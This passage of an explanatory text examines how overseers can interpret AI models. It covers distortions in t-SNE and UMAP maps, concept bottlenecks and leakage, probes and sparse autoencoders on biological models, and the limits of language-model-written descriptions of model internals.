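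The cancellation also means that tiny changes in the data can greatly change the map. If we add 1,000 instead of 100, the squared distances become 1,001 and 1,009. Dividing them all by 1,005, which t-SNE also ignores, gives 0.996 and 1.004. The same steps can turn any data set into one whose items are all almost exactly the same distance apart, without changing its map. Any two maps that t-SNE can produce with the same number of dots, however different they look, can therefore come from two almost identical data sets. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 items at equal distances, changed the squared distances by no more than 1 per cent, and obtained strikingly different maps.

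They designed those changes deliberately, and ordinary measurement error would be unlikely to produce a picture chosen in advance. Another of their experiments used a less precise change. They sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE displayed as two clusters. When they added one point at the average of all 400, the clusters disappeared from the map. In so many dimensions, random points lie at about the same distance *r* from their centre and about 1.4*r* from each other, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and took a large part of their shares. UMAP reacted less to a single added point, though several could change the shapes of its clusters. Real data could contain a point at the average, for example if an engineer fills in a failed recording with each sensor's average.

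### Faults that land among normal readings

t-SNE maps are poorly suited to finding outliers, such as a machine whose telemetry embedding is unlike any other. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those other points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They prove that this ratio is at most about 3.27 on any finished t-SNE map of a large data set, even if it was a million in the original data.

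This happens because an item's shares always add up to 1, however far away the item is. If a faulty machine is 1,000 units from its nearest neighbour, the software increases σ until the machine has as many effective neighbours as any other. But on the map, a dot's total affinity shrinks as it moves away from the rest. If the machine's dot were very distant, it would have much less affinity than the machine has in the data, so the software would pull it back in.

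The theorem alone is not alarming, because a dot separated from the others by three times their entire width would be hard to miss. The experiments are more worrying. On the maps, the separation seldom exceeded 0.2 times that width, and some outliers landed among the other dots. In one data set of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with the honest records.

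In fault monitoring, the map can therefore fail when the engineer most needs it. A known fault may form a cluster with earlier examples, but a new kind of fault has none, so its dot may end up beside healthy machines, where the engineer has no reason to investigate it. Distances in the embedding would work better. If healthy readings are usually 1 to 3 units from their nearest neighbour and today's is 40 units away, a simple threshold can raise an alarm without a map. Standard t-SNE also has no rule for placing a new item on an existing map, so a live display would need either an approximation or a new map each time.

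*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists outlier identification among the tasks that suit t-SNE and UMAP, based on a user study in which people identified outliers better with these maps than with PCA. Telling a stray dot from a member of a cluster is a reasonable test of a map's readability, but it doesn't help if the method has already moved the outlier into the cluster, so the fraud experiment is a better guide for safety monitoring.

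### How many neighbours fit on a page

A better algorithm might fix some of these faults, but no algorithm can always keep neighbours closer together than non-neighbours on a flat map. Suppose one item has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other. On the map, all six dots must lie within some distance *r* of the first item's dot and more than *r* from each other. Seen from that dot, any two of them must then be more than 60 degrees apart, so at most five can fit around it.

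Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, generalize this. They represent a data set as a network in which links join neighbours. A map preserves the network if linked items are closer than some distance *r* and unlinked items are at least α*r* apart. With α = 1, a reader could recover every link by measuring distances on the map. With a smaller α, some strangers may come closer than some neighbours. The main result is that for almost all networks, the number of dimensions needed must grow with the number of items *n*, even if the map may use an unusual kind of geometry:

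dimension ≥ (log *n* − 2 log 2) / (2 log(8/α))

With α = 1, the formula doesn't rule out a flat map until there are more than about a million items. For 10,000 items, it gives a lower bound on the map's dimension of (9.21 − 1.39)/(2 × 2.08), or about 1.9. The paper calls a space *d*-dimensional if covering a full-size disc or ball takes at most 2ᵈ half-size ones. A flat page needs more than four discs but no more than eight, so it counts as three-dimensional, and the bound must exceed three to rule out a flat map.

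The result for ordinary (Euclidean) distances is far stronger. With α = 1, almost all networks need at least *n*/15 − 1/4 dimensions, which is about 666 for 10,000 items. But most of these networks look nothing like the ones in t-SNE or UMAP. A network drawn at random from all possible networks links each item to about half of the others, so each of the 10,000 items would have about 5,000 neighbours, whereas UMAP normally uses 15. If every item has the same small number of neighbours, the required dimension grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and the paper's explicit lower bound for 15 neighbours is about 1.6.

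Real data are also easier to map faithfully than random networks, because two neighbours of the same item are often neighbours of each other. The theorems show that no method can guarantee a faithful flat map of every data set, but finding out how badly a particular map of heartbeats or DNA has failed requires comparing that map with its data.

### What people read into the maps

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, a field whose researchers ought to know projection methods well. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31, and more than 40 per cent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Researchers often used t-SNE and UMAP to judge how far apart or how dense clusters were, although neither method is designed to preserve that information.

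The team also interviewed 12 people who regularly use such maps. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated groups, four of them without understanding what the settings did. Three chose UMAP because they feared that reviewers might object to anything less familiar. The sample is small. The review also counted a paper as misusing a method if the method didn't suit the task, without checking whether the conclusion was wrong. Still, choosing the settings that give the clearest separation will reliably produce clusters, even when they don't mean anything.

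Researchers in other sciences rely more on PCA. Cashman and colleagues counted 21,249 publications outside computer science, mathematics and engineering that cited projection methods, and read a sample of 71 from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Comparing clusters was the most common use, in 65 per cent of the sample. Many papers used the map as an informal test. In one, researchers measured honey with a sensor called an electronic tongue. A PCA map separated the samples by type of flower, and the researchers concluded that the sensor could distinguish the types.

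This inference is safer with PCA than with t-SNE, because a gap on a PCA map is a real gap in the data. The map still doesn't show what caused the gap. If all the acacia honey came from one beekeeper, the sensor might have responded to the jars rather than the honey. The absence of a gap is even less informative. In another study in the sample, researchers tried to distinguish species of turmeric from their spectra and attributed PCA's failure to separate them to variation in the measurements. They then switched to a method that uses the species labels and found three groups. But such a method looks for ways to separate the labeled groups and may succeed by chance when there are few samples and many measurements, so the result needs to be tested on new samples.

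Some papers even ran statistical tests on the map's coordinates. When somebody picks out clusters on a map and tests them with the same data that produced the map, the test can find a significant difference even if the data contain no separate groups. In the same way, if we split a crowd of people into a tall half and a short half, a test will find a highly significant difference in height.

The fiercest argument over these maps has been in single-cell genomics, which measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands or millions of cells. The 2019 tutorial *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* recommended UMAP for exploring such data, but warned that t-SNE may exaggerate differences between populations of cells. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argued that reducing so many dimensions to two inevitably causes large distortions,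 and that the maps do more harm than good even for exploration. They recommended projections designed to test a specific hypothesis.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that Chari and Pachter had used the wrong measures. They agreed that t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve distances, but showed that the maps do preserve information about neighbours and cell types. A biologist can reasonably use such a map to see whether an unlabelled cell falls among the neurons, but the gap between two clusters isn't a reliable guide to how closely those cell types are related.

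The standard workflow also limits the harm that distorted maps can do. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* describes this workflow as running PCA, linking neighbouring cells into a network, and then using that network both to find clusters and to draw the UMAP map. Because the clusters come from the network, distortions in the map can't change them, though they can change what a reader believes about the clusters.

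### The All of Us map

In February 2024, *Nature* published a UMAP plot from All of Us, a research programme that aims to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. Each dot was a person, and its colour showed the race or ethnicity the person had reported. The dots appeared to form distinct clusters that matched those categories.

Some geneticists objected within days. In *'All of Us' genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race* (Kozlov, 2024), Ewan Birney of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory said that many people would take such figures as support for the view that race and ethnicity closely follow genetics.

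In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) tried to show how the map could mislead, using similar data from another project. The sample included African Americans and Puerto Ricans, two groups with both West African and European ancestry, along with people from Nigeria, Britain and Spain. UMAP separated the two American groups into distinct clusters, with a few people from each group in the other group's cluster. PCA instead spread them along a continuous band between the Europeans and the West Africans, which fits the history of both populations.

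UMAP can break up a band like this because it links people only to their nearest neighbours. Suppose ancestry varies smoothly from 0 to 100 per cent, but the sample has slightly fewer people near 50 per cent. Most people at 45 per cent will have more neighbours below them than above, and most people at 55 per cent will have more above than below. Few links cross the middle, and repulsion between the two sides can turn the thin patch into an empty gap. De Bodt and colleagues describe a similar effect, where a child with parents from two continents may appear inside one continent's cluster instead of between the two.

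PCA maps also leave out information. In de Bodt and colleagues' genotype data, the first two components omitted more than 94 per cent of the variance, and some people who overlapped on the PCA map were well apart along the third component. A later analysis of the All of Us data provides better evidence of how the groups relate. According to Live Science's *People's racial and ethnic identities don't reflect their genetic ancestry*, it found gradients of genetic variation that cut across racial and ethnic categories, and more variation within the categories than between them. So people might misread the All of Us map, and its most striking feature, the separation between groups, also misrepresented the data.

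### What the maps are good for

Linderman and Steinerberger, and Arora and colleagues, proved that if a data set contains sufficiently round and well-separated clusters, t-SNE will display them as clusters. This is consistent with the result of Bergam and colleagues that clusters on the map don't imply strong clusters in the data. It is also consistent with the result of Snoeck and colleagues, since a map can put every cell in the right cluster and still get many of the cells' nearest neighbours wrong.

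The guarantee doesn't cover every real data set. Bergam and colleagues cite earlier work that found data sets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show, even after reasonable adjustment of its settings. Those data didn't meet the conditions of the proofs. An overseer who sees no clusters on a map therefore can't conclude that the data have none.

De Bodt and colleagues compare the maps to microscopes, because they can reveal things nobody thought to look for. Their own maps have revealed clusters of retracted papers in a collection of research abstracts and a common precursor of two cell types. The maps can also show problems in the data, such as duplicates, wrong labels, and differences between batches of samples.

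This last use could be especially valuable to an overseer. In the earlier example, a network detected cancer from a fault in one hospital's spectrometer. If a chemist mapped the network's embeddings and coloured each dot by hospital instead of by diagnosis, the confounder might be obvious at once. Hospital clusters would give the chemist a specific suspicion to test, even if the distances on the map were wrong. They wouldn't prove that the network relied on the fault, and their absence wouldn't rule this out.

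### Repairs, and checks against the original data

Some newer methods try to preserve what t-SNE and UMAP lose. densMAP adds a term to UMAP's objective that favors maps in which sparse regions look sparse and dense regions look dense. UMATO preserves the distances between points better than UMAP does. Jeon and colleagues recommend choosing a method to suit the question, though experts they interviewed said that t-SNE and UMAP have better software than most alternatives, which keeps people using them.

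Distortion displays mark the unreliable parts of a map without changing its layout. The simplest kind colours each dot by the share of its original neighbours that remain its neighbours on the map. If only three of an item's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding are among the ten dots nearest to it on the map, its score is 0.3, and the viewer knows not to trust its position. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a software package that lets biologists explore such distortions in UMAP and t-SNE maps. These displays are useful because a map can be accurate in one area and badly wrong in another, which a single quality score for the whole map would hide.

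Running the method many times can show which features of a map depend on chance. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) made up to 1,000 UMAP maps of each of 31 data sets, with the same settings every time. They rotated and scaled the maps to line them up, then placed each dot at its median position. For one artificial data set made of circles, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run, but the median map showed the true clusters. They also drew an ellipse around each dot to show how far it moved between runs.

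Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a pattern is real. When Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP 1,000 times on the same points drawn from a single round, featureless cloud, the maps were almost identical, and all of them showed dense and sparse patches that the cloud did not have. UMAP had reproduced chance features of that particular sample. Irizarry found that two samples from one such distribution gave different maps, each with meaningless separations. Nylund and colleagues therefore suggest adding a little random noise to the data before each run. Noise of 1 or 5 per cent reduced the false patches without much effect on standard measures of quality. Nylund and colleagues haven't yet tested whether any of their displays lead people to better conclusions.

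Even with these repairs, whatever a map suggests still needs to be checked in the original space. De Bodt and colleagues advise against running any further analysis on a two-dimensional map, and recommend independent tests of whatever it suggests. Suppose a map of telemetry embeddings shows a small island of 40 readings. An engineer can calculate the island's silhouette score from the full embeddings, and list the nearest neighbours of a few readings to see whether they belong together. If the island seems real, the engineer can write a membership rule, such as a maximum distance from the island's centre, and see whether next month's readings form the same group.

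The silhouette score can be low even when the groups exist. In the example with squared distances of 101 and 109, it was only 0.04, although every item's nearest neighbours were in its own cluster. A low score means that the groups differ little compared with the overall spread, and that spread may just be noise. The engineer needs both the score and the list of neighbours, which can show whether the groups exist at all.

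These checks can show that the 40 readings are alike in the embedding, but not what they have in common. The engineer can colour the map by machine, date or temperature and look for a match, but this works only for properties that somebody has thought to record.

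## Naming what the model represents: concepts, features and generated text

An engineer who has found 40 similar readings on a map of embeddings still needs a word for what they share. A term like "thermal stress" or "worn bearing" would help the engineer decide what to do next. Three ways to get such words are to build them into the model before training it, to search a trained model for numbers that match them, and to have a language model, a program trained to produce text, write a description.

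### Building the terms into the model

A concept bottleneck is a model in two parts. The first part turns the input into a short list of quantities that experts have chosen and named, and the second predicts the output from that list alone. De Felice and colleagues write the standard design as:

*P*(*Y*, **c** | *x*) = *P*(*Y* | **c**) × *P*(**c** | *x*)

Here *x* is the input, **c** is the list of concepts and *Y* is the output. The term *P*(*Y* | **c**) doesn't contain *x*, so the input can affect the output only through the concepts.

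For the bearing whose temperature went 88, 93, 96, 91 °C, with a critical temperature of 90 °C, the first part of the model might output "overheating: yes" and "thermal stress: 10". The second part might warn of failure whenever the stress exceeds 8. If a technician then finds that a loose sensor caused the 96 and that the true reading was 89, the corrected stress is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The engineer types in 4, and the warning disappears. Researchers call this a concept intervention. Heat maps don't allow it, because editing a score on the map doesn't change the model's output.

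De Felice and colleagues want to extend this design to data that change over time. They call a model semantically aligned if its variables equal the expert's concepts and the rules that connect them respect what the expert knows. Overheating is an instantaneous concept, because it describes the machine now. Thermal stress is a dynamic concept, because it builds up and the engineer wants to forecast it. The definition has a condition for each:

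instantaneous: *P*(*U*ₜ = *C*ₜ | readings up to *t*) = 1

dynamic: *P*(*Z*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ₊₁ | readings up to *t*) = 1

*U* and *Z* are the model's variables, and *C* is the matching concept. The dynamic condition requires that a variable that equals thermal stress now still equals it after the model's next update. Without this condition, small errors could compound. If a stress figure lost 2 per cent of its value at every one-second update, less than a third would remain after a minute.

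The standard for rules between concepts is looser, because experts seldom know these rules exactly. An engineer may not know the law of wear but may be sure that more thermal stress never reduces wear. A rule is aligned if the engineer would allow it. For training, De Felice and colleagues suggest minimizing a weighted sum of the errors in the final prediction, the current concepts and the forecast concepts. They describe this objective as speculation.

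An obvious objection is that somebody has to know the concepts in advance and label them in the training data. Thermal stress is easy to label because it can be calculated with a formula. But a bottleneck designed in 2022 to tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph would not have included the darker ring around the optic disc, because nobody had proposed it yet. De Felice and colleagues reply that engineers can label only some of the readings, for example every tenth one. They add that language models can propose and label concepts, and that other programs can extract candidate concepts from trained models. The last two suggestions save labour, but they also introduce the problems of the other two approaches.

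### Information that leaks around the concepts

A concept list that leaves out something relevant can also make the model less accurate. Designers often respond by adding unnamed numbers that bypass the bottleneck. Even without these, the concept values can carry information unrelated to the concept, which is called leakage.

Suppose the model gives overheating as a probability. Both 0.91 and 0.93 mean that the bearing is almost certainly too hot. Because training rewards accurate failure warnings, the first part could learn to output 0.93 for an old type of bearing and 0.91 for a new one, and the second part could learn to treat the difference as a sign of failure. The engineer would see a 93 per cent probability of overheating and a warning, with no reason to suspect that the bearing's type had affected either. If the engineer confirmed the overheating and set the value to 1, the hidden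 signal would be lost and the prediction could get worse, even though the correction was right. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which corrections reduced accuracy, and notes that leakage is more likely when the concepts don't fully describe the task.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that round each concept to yes or no, which leaves no decimals through which other information can leak. But these models also lose most of what the concept list leaves out. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) therefore argues that some leakage is necessary when the list is incomplete, and that it does no harm if corrections leave the leaked information in place. That is a good argument about accuracy, but it is less reassuring to an overseer who wants to know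 why the model issued a warning, because part of the reason is still in numbers that nobody has named.

Leakage is also hard to measure, because a low leakage score is reassuring only if the output depends on the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scores leakage by how much more a predicted concept reveals about the correct output than the concept's true value does. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052, two designs that are more flexible scored 0.098 and 0.108, and a fourth design scored 0.002. The fourth design predicts the output from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts did not need to carry extra information about the output.

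### Probes: looking for a known concept

De Felice and colleagues reject the common view that explaining a model after training is enough, because the explanation comes from a second model, which may extract patterns that the first model doesn't use. But a laboratory that already has a model without a bottleneck can only examine the model's internals or replace it.

The simplest way to find what a model represents is to use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) looked for antibiotic resistance in Evo 2, a model trained to predict the next letter of DNA. They ran bacterial genes through Evo 2 and saved the 4,096 numbers that layer 26 produced for each letter. Without changing Evo 2, they trained a probe that scores each letter with a weighted sum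 of its 4,096 numbers, then averages the scores over the region. If three letters scored 2, −1 and 5, the average would be 2. A second probe also learned how much weight to give each letter in the average. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the same scores would give 0.2 − 0.1 + 4 = 4.1. The AUC was 0.89 for the plain average and 0.98 for the weighted one.

A probe meant to detect resistance genes can easily detect a correlated property instead. If resistance genes were usually longer than other genes, for example, the probe might just measure length. Guntoro and colleagues therefore paired each of 2,229 resistance genes with another gene of similar length and with a similar proportion of G and C, nearly always from the same genome. They also tested the probes only on genomes outside the training data.

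These results are good evidence that Evo 2's internal numbers contain information about resistance. They don't show that Evo 2 uses this information when it predicts DNA, because the probe, which is separate from Evo 2, learned to pick it out. Like a bottleneck, a probe can find only what people have already named and labelled.

### Sparse autoencoders: finding features first and naming them later

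A sparse autoencoder finds features without labels. It addresses a problem that *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes in protein models, where a single number in an embedding may combine several properties, such as an amino acid's size and charge. An embedding of 1,000 numbers can represent many more than 1,000 properties if each property corresponds to a direction (a particular combination of the numbers) and only a few properties are present at once.

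The autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It converts an embedding *x* into a longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from them:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*)

*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *c*

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the tables *W*ₑ and *W*_d and the constants *b* and *c* to minimize:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ⱼ

The first term penalizes a poor copy, and the second penalizes using many features. Suppose the embedding is (3, 4) and the dictionary of features contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the embedding exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The coefficients add up to 7 with two features and 5 with one, so training favours the single feature. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the few largest features.

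The result is a numbered list of features. To name one, a researcher collects the inputs that activate it most strongly and looks for something they have in common.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, did this for Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on the gene activity of tens of millions of cells. He trained an autoencoder for each layer of each model. Each Geneformer autoencoder had 4,608 features, with 32 active at a time. For each feature, he took the 20 genes that activated it most and compared them with lists of related genes in five databases. If a list contains 100 of the 2,000 genes in a cell, 20 random genes will include about one of them, so a feature whose top 20 include eight would get the list's name. One feature responded most to CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK, so it got the label "cell cycle".

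Geneformer had 82,525 features that were active at least occasionally, and 52.4 per cent of them matched at least one list. scGPT had 24,527, of which 31.0 per cent matched. Kendiukhov takes the first figure to mean that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts. But the figure mostly reflects the dictionary size he chose, because 18 layers with 4,608 features each make 82,944, and only 419 of those were never active. Although features at neighbouring layers rarely resembled each other, two of them could still represent the same process in different ways.

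Some of the names seem to describe what the model computes. Kendiukhov switched off 50 features of one Geneformer layer, one at a time. Switching off the typical feature changed the outputs for genes in its named group 2.36 times as much as the outputs for other genes. A similar test on scGPT found no such difference, perhaps because the test used stand-in values for gene activity.

We can learn little about cause and effect from these names, though. Genes that are active together often belong to the same process, so a model can learn the group without learning which gene controls the others. Kendiukhov used data from cells in which researchers had turned down one gene at a time, including the genes for 48 transcription factors, proteins that control other genes. Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 per cent of cases. But the changed features matched a factor's known target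 genes for only 3 of the 48 factors. After he retrained the autoencoders on a wider range of tissues, the number rose to 5, none of them among the original 3.

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes go together but very little about which ones control which. The retraining makes it less likely that a narrow choice of cells explains the result, but both tests used the same database of known targets, which he acknowledges is far from complete. A feature that correctly tracked an unrecorded target would have counted as a failure. Even so, labeling a feature "targets of factor X" does not show that the model has learned what X does.

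### What the percentage of named features measures

Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) used a stricter rule in *RumiFold*. They trained a language model, also called RumiFold, to predict the shapes of proteins and then to answer questions about what the proteins do. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the model's internal representation of each protein and compared the features with the Swiss-Prot database. A feature got a label only if it predicted an annotation on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size. After RumiFold was trained on protein function, 13.7 per cent of the features got a label, compared with 1.1 per cent in the untrained dictionary.

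The untrained dictionary is a useful control because, with thousands of features and thousands of annotations, some will match by chance. But the 13.7 per cent figure doesn't measure how well RumiFold represents proteins. The share was 13.6 per cent before the function training and 21.3 per cent in the raw embeddings that RumiFold takes as input. Most of the labelled features in the raw embeddings responded to a family of related proteins, while RumiFold had more features for specific working parts. Of 69 kinds of active site, where an enzyme's chemistry happens, 7 had their own feature in the raw embeddings, 13 in RumiFold before function training and 19 after it.

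The share of features that can be named also depends heavily on the vocabulary allowed for names. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) named 57 per cent of the features at the fourth layer of ESM-2, a small protein model, by matching whole proteins to a standard database. When they also allowed names based on position, short sequence patterns and the local curve and twist of the protein's backbone, the figure rose to 93.5 per cent. Their rule was easier to pass, since a name only had to fit better than it fitted randomly shuffled data. For ESMC, a larger protein model, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 wrote a description for each of 16,384 features.

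| Model | How a feature gets a name | Share named |
|---|---|---|
| RumiFold, after function training | It predicts a database entry on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary does | 13.7% |
| scGPT | Its top 20 genes overlap a known list more than chance would explain | 31.0% |
| Geneformer | Same rule as scGPT | 52.4% |
| ESM-2, fourth layer | Any of several kinds of annotation, including shape, fits better than chance | 93.5% |
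| ESMC | GPT-5 writes a description | 100% |

The naming rule can't account for the whole range, because the models also differ. But a percentage of this kind means little unless the naming rule is reported with it.

DNA models also have features with familiar names. According to Guntoro and colleagues, the Evo 2 team had earlier found features for general elements of a genome, including prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's own. Guntoro's group used the autoencoder released for Evo 2 to search for resistance features. They found some candidates, but the results were less consistent than those from the probes. They picked and displayed the candidates on the same data, so the candidates still need an independent check.

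A correct name can also be uninformative. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (Guan, He and Zhang, 2025) reports that some features of a small DNA model matched known binding motifs. Another feature was active wherever the letter was C, so its name only repeats information already in the input.

### Features without a name

Suppose one feature of a blood-cell model responds to 20 genes that do not appear together on any list. The feature may be noise from the autoencoder's training, or an artefact, for example if those genes become more active when a blood sample sits too long before processing. It may also be a biological process that nobody has described. A database search cannot distinguish these cases because it finds no match in any of them.

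A match doesn't rule out an artefact either. If the delay activates genes on a list called "response to stress", the feature will get a biological name even though it tracks how the laboratory handled the sample.

Kendiukhov tried to find out what the unnamed features were. Only 2 to 3 per cent of them formed groups with similar top genes, but 95 to 98.5 per cent tended to be active at the same time as named features. He rightly doubts that this shows they belong to the same processes, because he had sorted each layer's features into just 6 to 12 large groups. These groups covered nearly all the features, so almost any feature would have shared a group with a named one. He concludes that most of the unnamed features are probably not random noise, but that nobody has yet shown them to be biologically meaningful.

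In *SAE-RNA*, Kim and Nam (2026) reach a similar view about a model of RNA, the molecule that cells copy from DNA. They write that without known annotations or an independent test, it is hard to tell a meaningful motif from a correlated pattern or noise.

If a feature reappears each time researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, it is less likely to be noise. But a real effect of sample handling will reappear too. To distinguish that effect from biology, researchers need samples with a different handling history, or an experiment.

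Matching against databases also favours what biologists already know. A database can't contain an undiscovered process, and it may record a known one incompletely. Suppose a feature picks out 100 amino acids that all form a certain kind of bond, but the database has recorded the bond for only 40 of them. The other 60 count as errors, so the feature's precision is 0.4 and its recall 1, which gives a combined score (F1) of 2 × 0.4 × 1 / 1.4 = 0.57. If the rule requires 0.6, the feature gets no name, even though every amino acid it picked out forms the bond. An equally accurate feature for a thoroughly studied bond would pass easily. Lu and colleagues point out that missing annotations lower their scores in this way. Well-studied genes also appear on more lists, which gives the features that respond to them more chances to match.

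*ProtSAE* (2025) uses known annotations while training the autoencoder, so that chosen features line up with chosen concepts. This should give names that fit the features better, but a match between a feature and a concept is then no longer independent evidence that the model had organized its knowledge around that concept.

A report that lists only the named features could mislead an overseer, because it will make the model look as if it reasons from textbook biology even if an unnamed feature determined the answer. When Lu and colleagues replaced RumiFold's internal record with the autoencoder's copy of it, the F1 score of the model's answers fell only from 0.781 to 0.774, so the features together hold nearly all the information the model uses to answer. But Lu and colleagues did not switch off individual features, so nobody knows how much of that information comes from the 86 per cent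 without a label.

### Having a language model write the description

Language models can produce a name for any feature. Kim and Nam gave GPT-5 a list of well-known RNA motifs and a summary of each feature: how many sequences activated it, which letters and short patterns were common there, where in the sequence they occurred, and whether they lay in a paired stem, a loop or some other structure. GPT-5 returned a short label and a reason. It labelled one feature "Poly-G, stem helix" because the feature responded to runs of G and about 55 per cent of its activity was in stems. The label leaves out the other 45 per cent, which was outside stems. Kim and Nam checked some of the labels against known structures, but could not check them all.

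ESMC has a description for every feature. This may mean that every feature is meaningful, or that GPT-5 writes something plausible whatever it is given. A good test would be to use the control from RumiFold and ask GPT-5 to describe features from an untrained dictionary.

Other systems skip the features and describe a model's internal activity directly. Most of this work is on language models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions in ordinary words about another model's activity, which is included in the prompt. The answers come with no indication of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) also cites a finding that about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

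A natural language autoencoder includes a check of its own. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, one language model turns the activity *h* into a description *z*, and another tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training minimizes the average of:

‖*h* − rebuilt(*z*)‖²

If the description leaves out too much, the second model will rebuild the activity poorly. But the formula rewards any description that lets the second model rebuild the activity well, whether or not the description is true. The descriptions included false claims about the text the model had received, and further training did not make these claims less frequent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that both models first learn from summaries written by Claude, another language model, so some of the descriptions' fluency comes from imitation.

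The describing model may also be drawing on its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. With the language model Llama, the better method was right 64 per cent of the time, and the same model did equally well when given only the original text and no internal activity.

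In a second experiment, Li and colleagues taught one model facts about invented people, such as their favourite food, and asked a second model to read those facts from the first one's activity. Both methods scored zero. They then reversed the roles, so that only the describing model had learned the facts. It answered correctly 12 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the method and the question, although the activity it was describing could not have contained the facts. Lucky guesses explain some of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers. Still, the result shows that a correct description isn't enough to establish where the information came from. The tests used fairly small models and mostly short factual questions, so larger systems may do better.

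### When the reader has only the sentence

Someone told that "the model noticed the floppy ears" can check the photograph for floppy ears. Researchers found false claims in the output of natural language autoencoders in much the same way, by comparing it with the text the model had received. But a chemist told that "the model detected raised protein levels" can't tell whether that is true by looking at a thousand intensities.

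Suppose software produces that sentence by passing a heat map's highest-scoring region, near wavenumber 1,002, to a language model. Phenylalanine, a component of proteins, has a Raman peak there, so the language model mentions protein. But the heat map contains only a position and a score. The words "raised" and "protein" are guesses from general knowledge, and the model being explained may have used a tiny shift in the peak's position instead. A wrong heat map would lead to an equally fluent but wrong sentence, so agreement between the two is no extra evidence. Checking the sentence against known chemistry is a weak test, because language models are very good at writing sentences that fit what chemists know.

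One remedy is to score named concepts without generating text about them. GRAIL, the method from Menadjiev and colleagues, scores parts of a heartbeat, measurements such as the height and width of the QRS complex, and the patient's age and sex, all on the same scale. For a model that detects an enlarged left ventricle, age had the highest average score, 1.66, compared with 1.43 for the QRS complex, and ranked first in 62.5 per cent of cases. A cardiologist can use that result directly, because a model that relies so heavily on age may be making too little use of the heartbeat. Menadjiev and colleagues have not yet tested GRAIL's explanations on doctors.

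Even these scores can be misinterpreted when put into prose. The GRAIL paper gives two medically reasonable interpretations of one 68-year-old's heartbeat, but they contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. According to a caption, the model correctly found no enlargement, mainly because of the QRS complex, although the patient's age counted toward enlargement. According to the main text, the model correctly found enlargement despite a normal QRS complex, which fits the lower voltage threshold that doctors apply at older ages.

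Models that generate their own explanations have the same problem. Lu and colleagues trained RumiFold to list a protein's important amino acids before stating its function. On 113 new proteins, the list and the function were both right for 57 and both wrong for 18. For the other 38, only one of them was right. In one case, RumiFold identified the correct aspartic acid but then classified the protein as a serine protease, a different kind of enzyme. A biochemist would catch that contradiction, but a wrong position in an otherwise consistent explanation would be much harder to notice.

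The lists had little to do with how RumiFold reached its answers. When Lu and colleagues erased the stored values for the amino acids that a statement cited, RumiFold still made the statement 93 per cent of the time. They also measured how well it predicted function with the lists in its prompt. It scored 0.624 with its own lists, 0.625 with lists from a different protein, and 0.683 with no list at all. An overseer could use this test on any system that writes explanations, by giving it another sample's heat map and seeing whether the paragraph it writes changes.

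Rezaei and Krishnan (2026), in *From Residuals to Reasons*, argue that fluent explanations are easy to produce, so they require each one to come with a formula. Their system fits a simple model to a table of data and shows a language model the cases with the largest errors. In one example, the simple model had to predict how much protein a test-tube mixture would produce. It predicted 0.58 for a mixture that yielded 0.72. The language model suggested that two ingredients, NAD and spermidine, reinforce each other, and wrote the correction 0.5 × NAD × spermidine. It later added a term for a third ingredient. With a weight of 0.28 on this correction, the prediction became 0.711.

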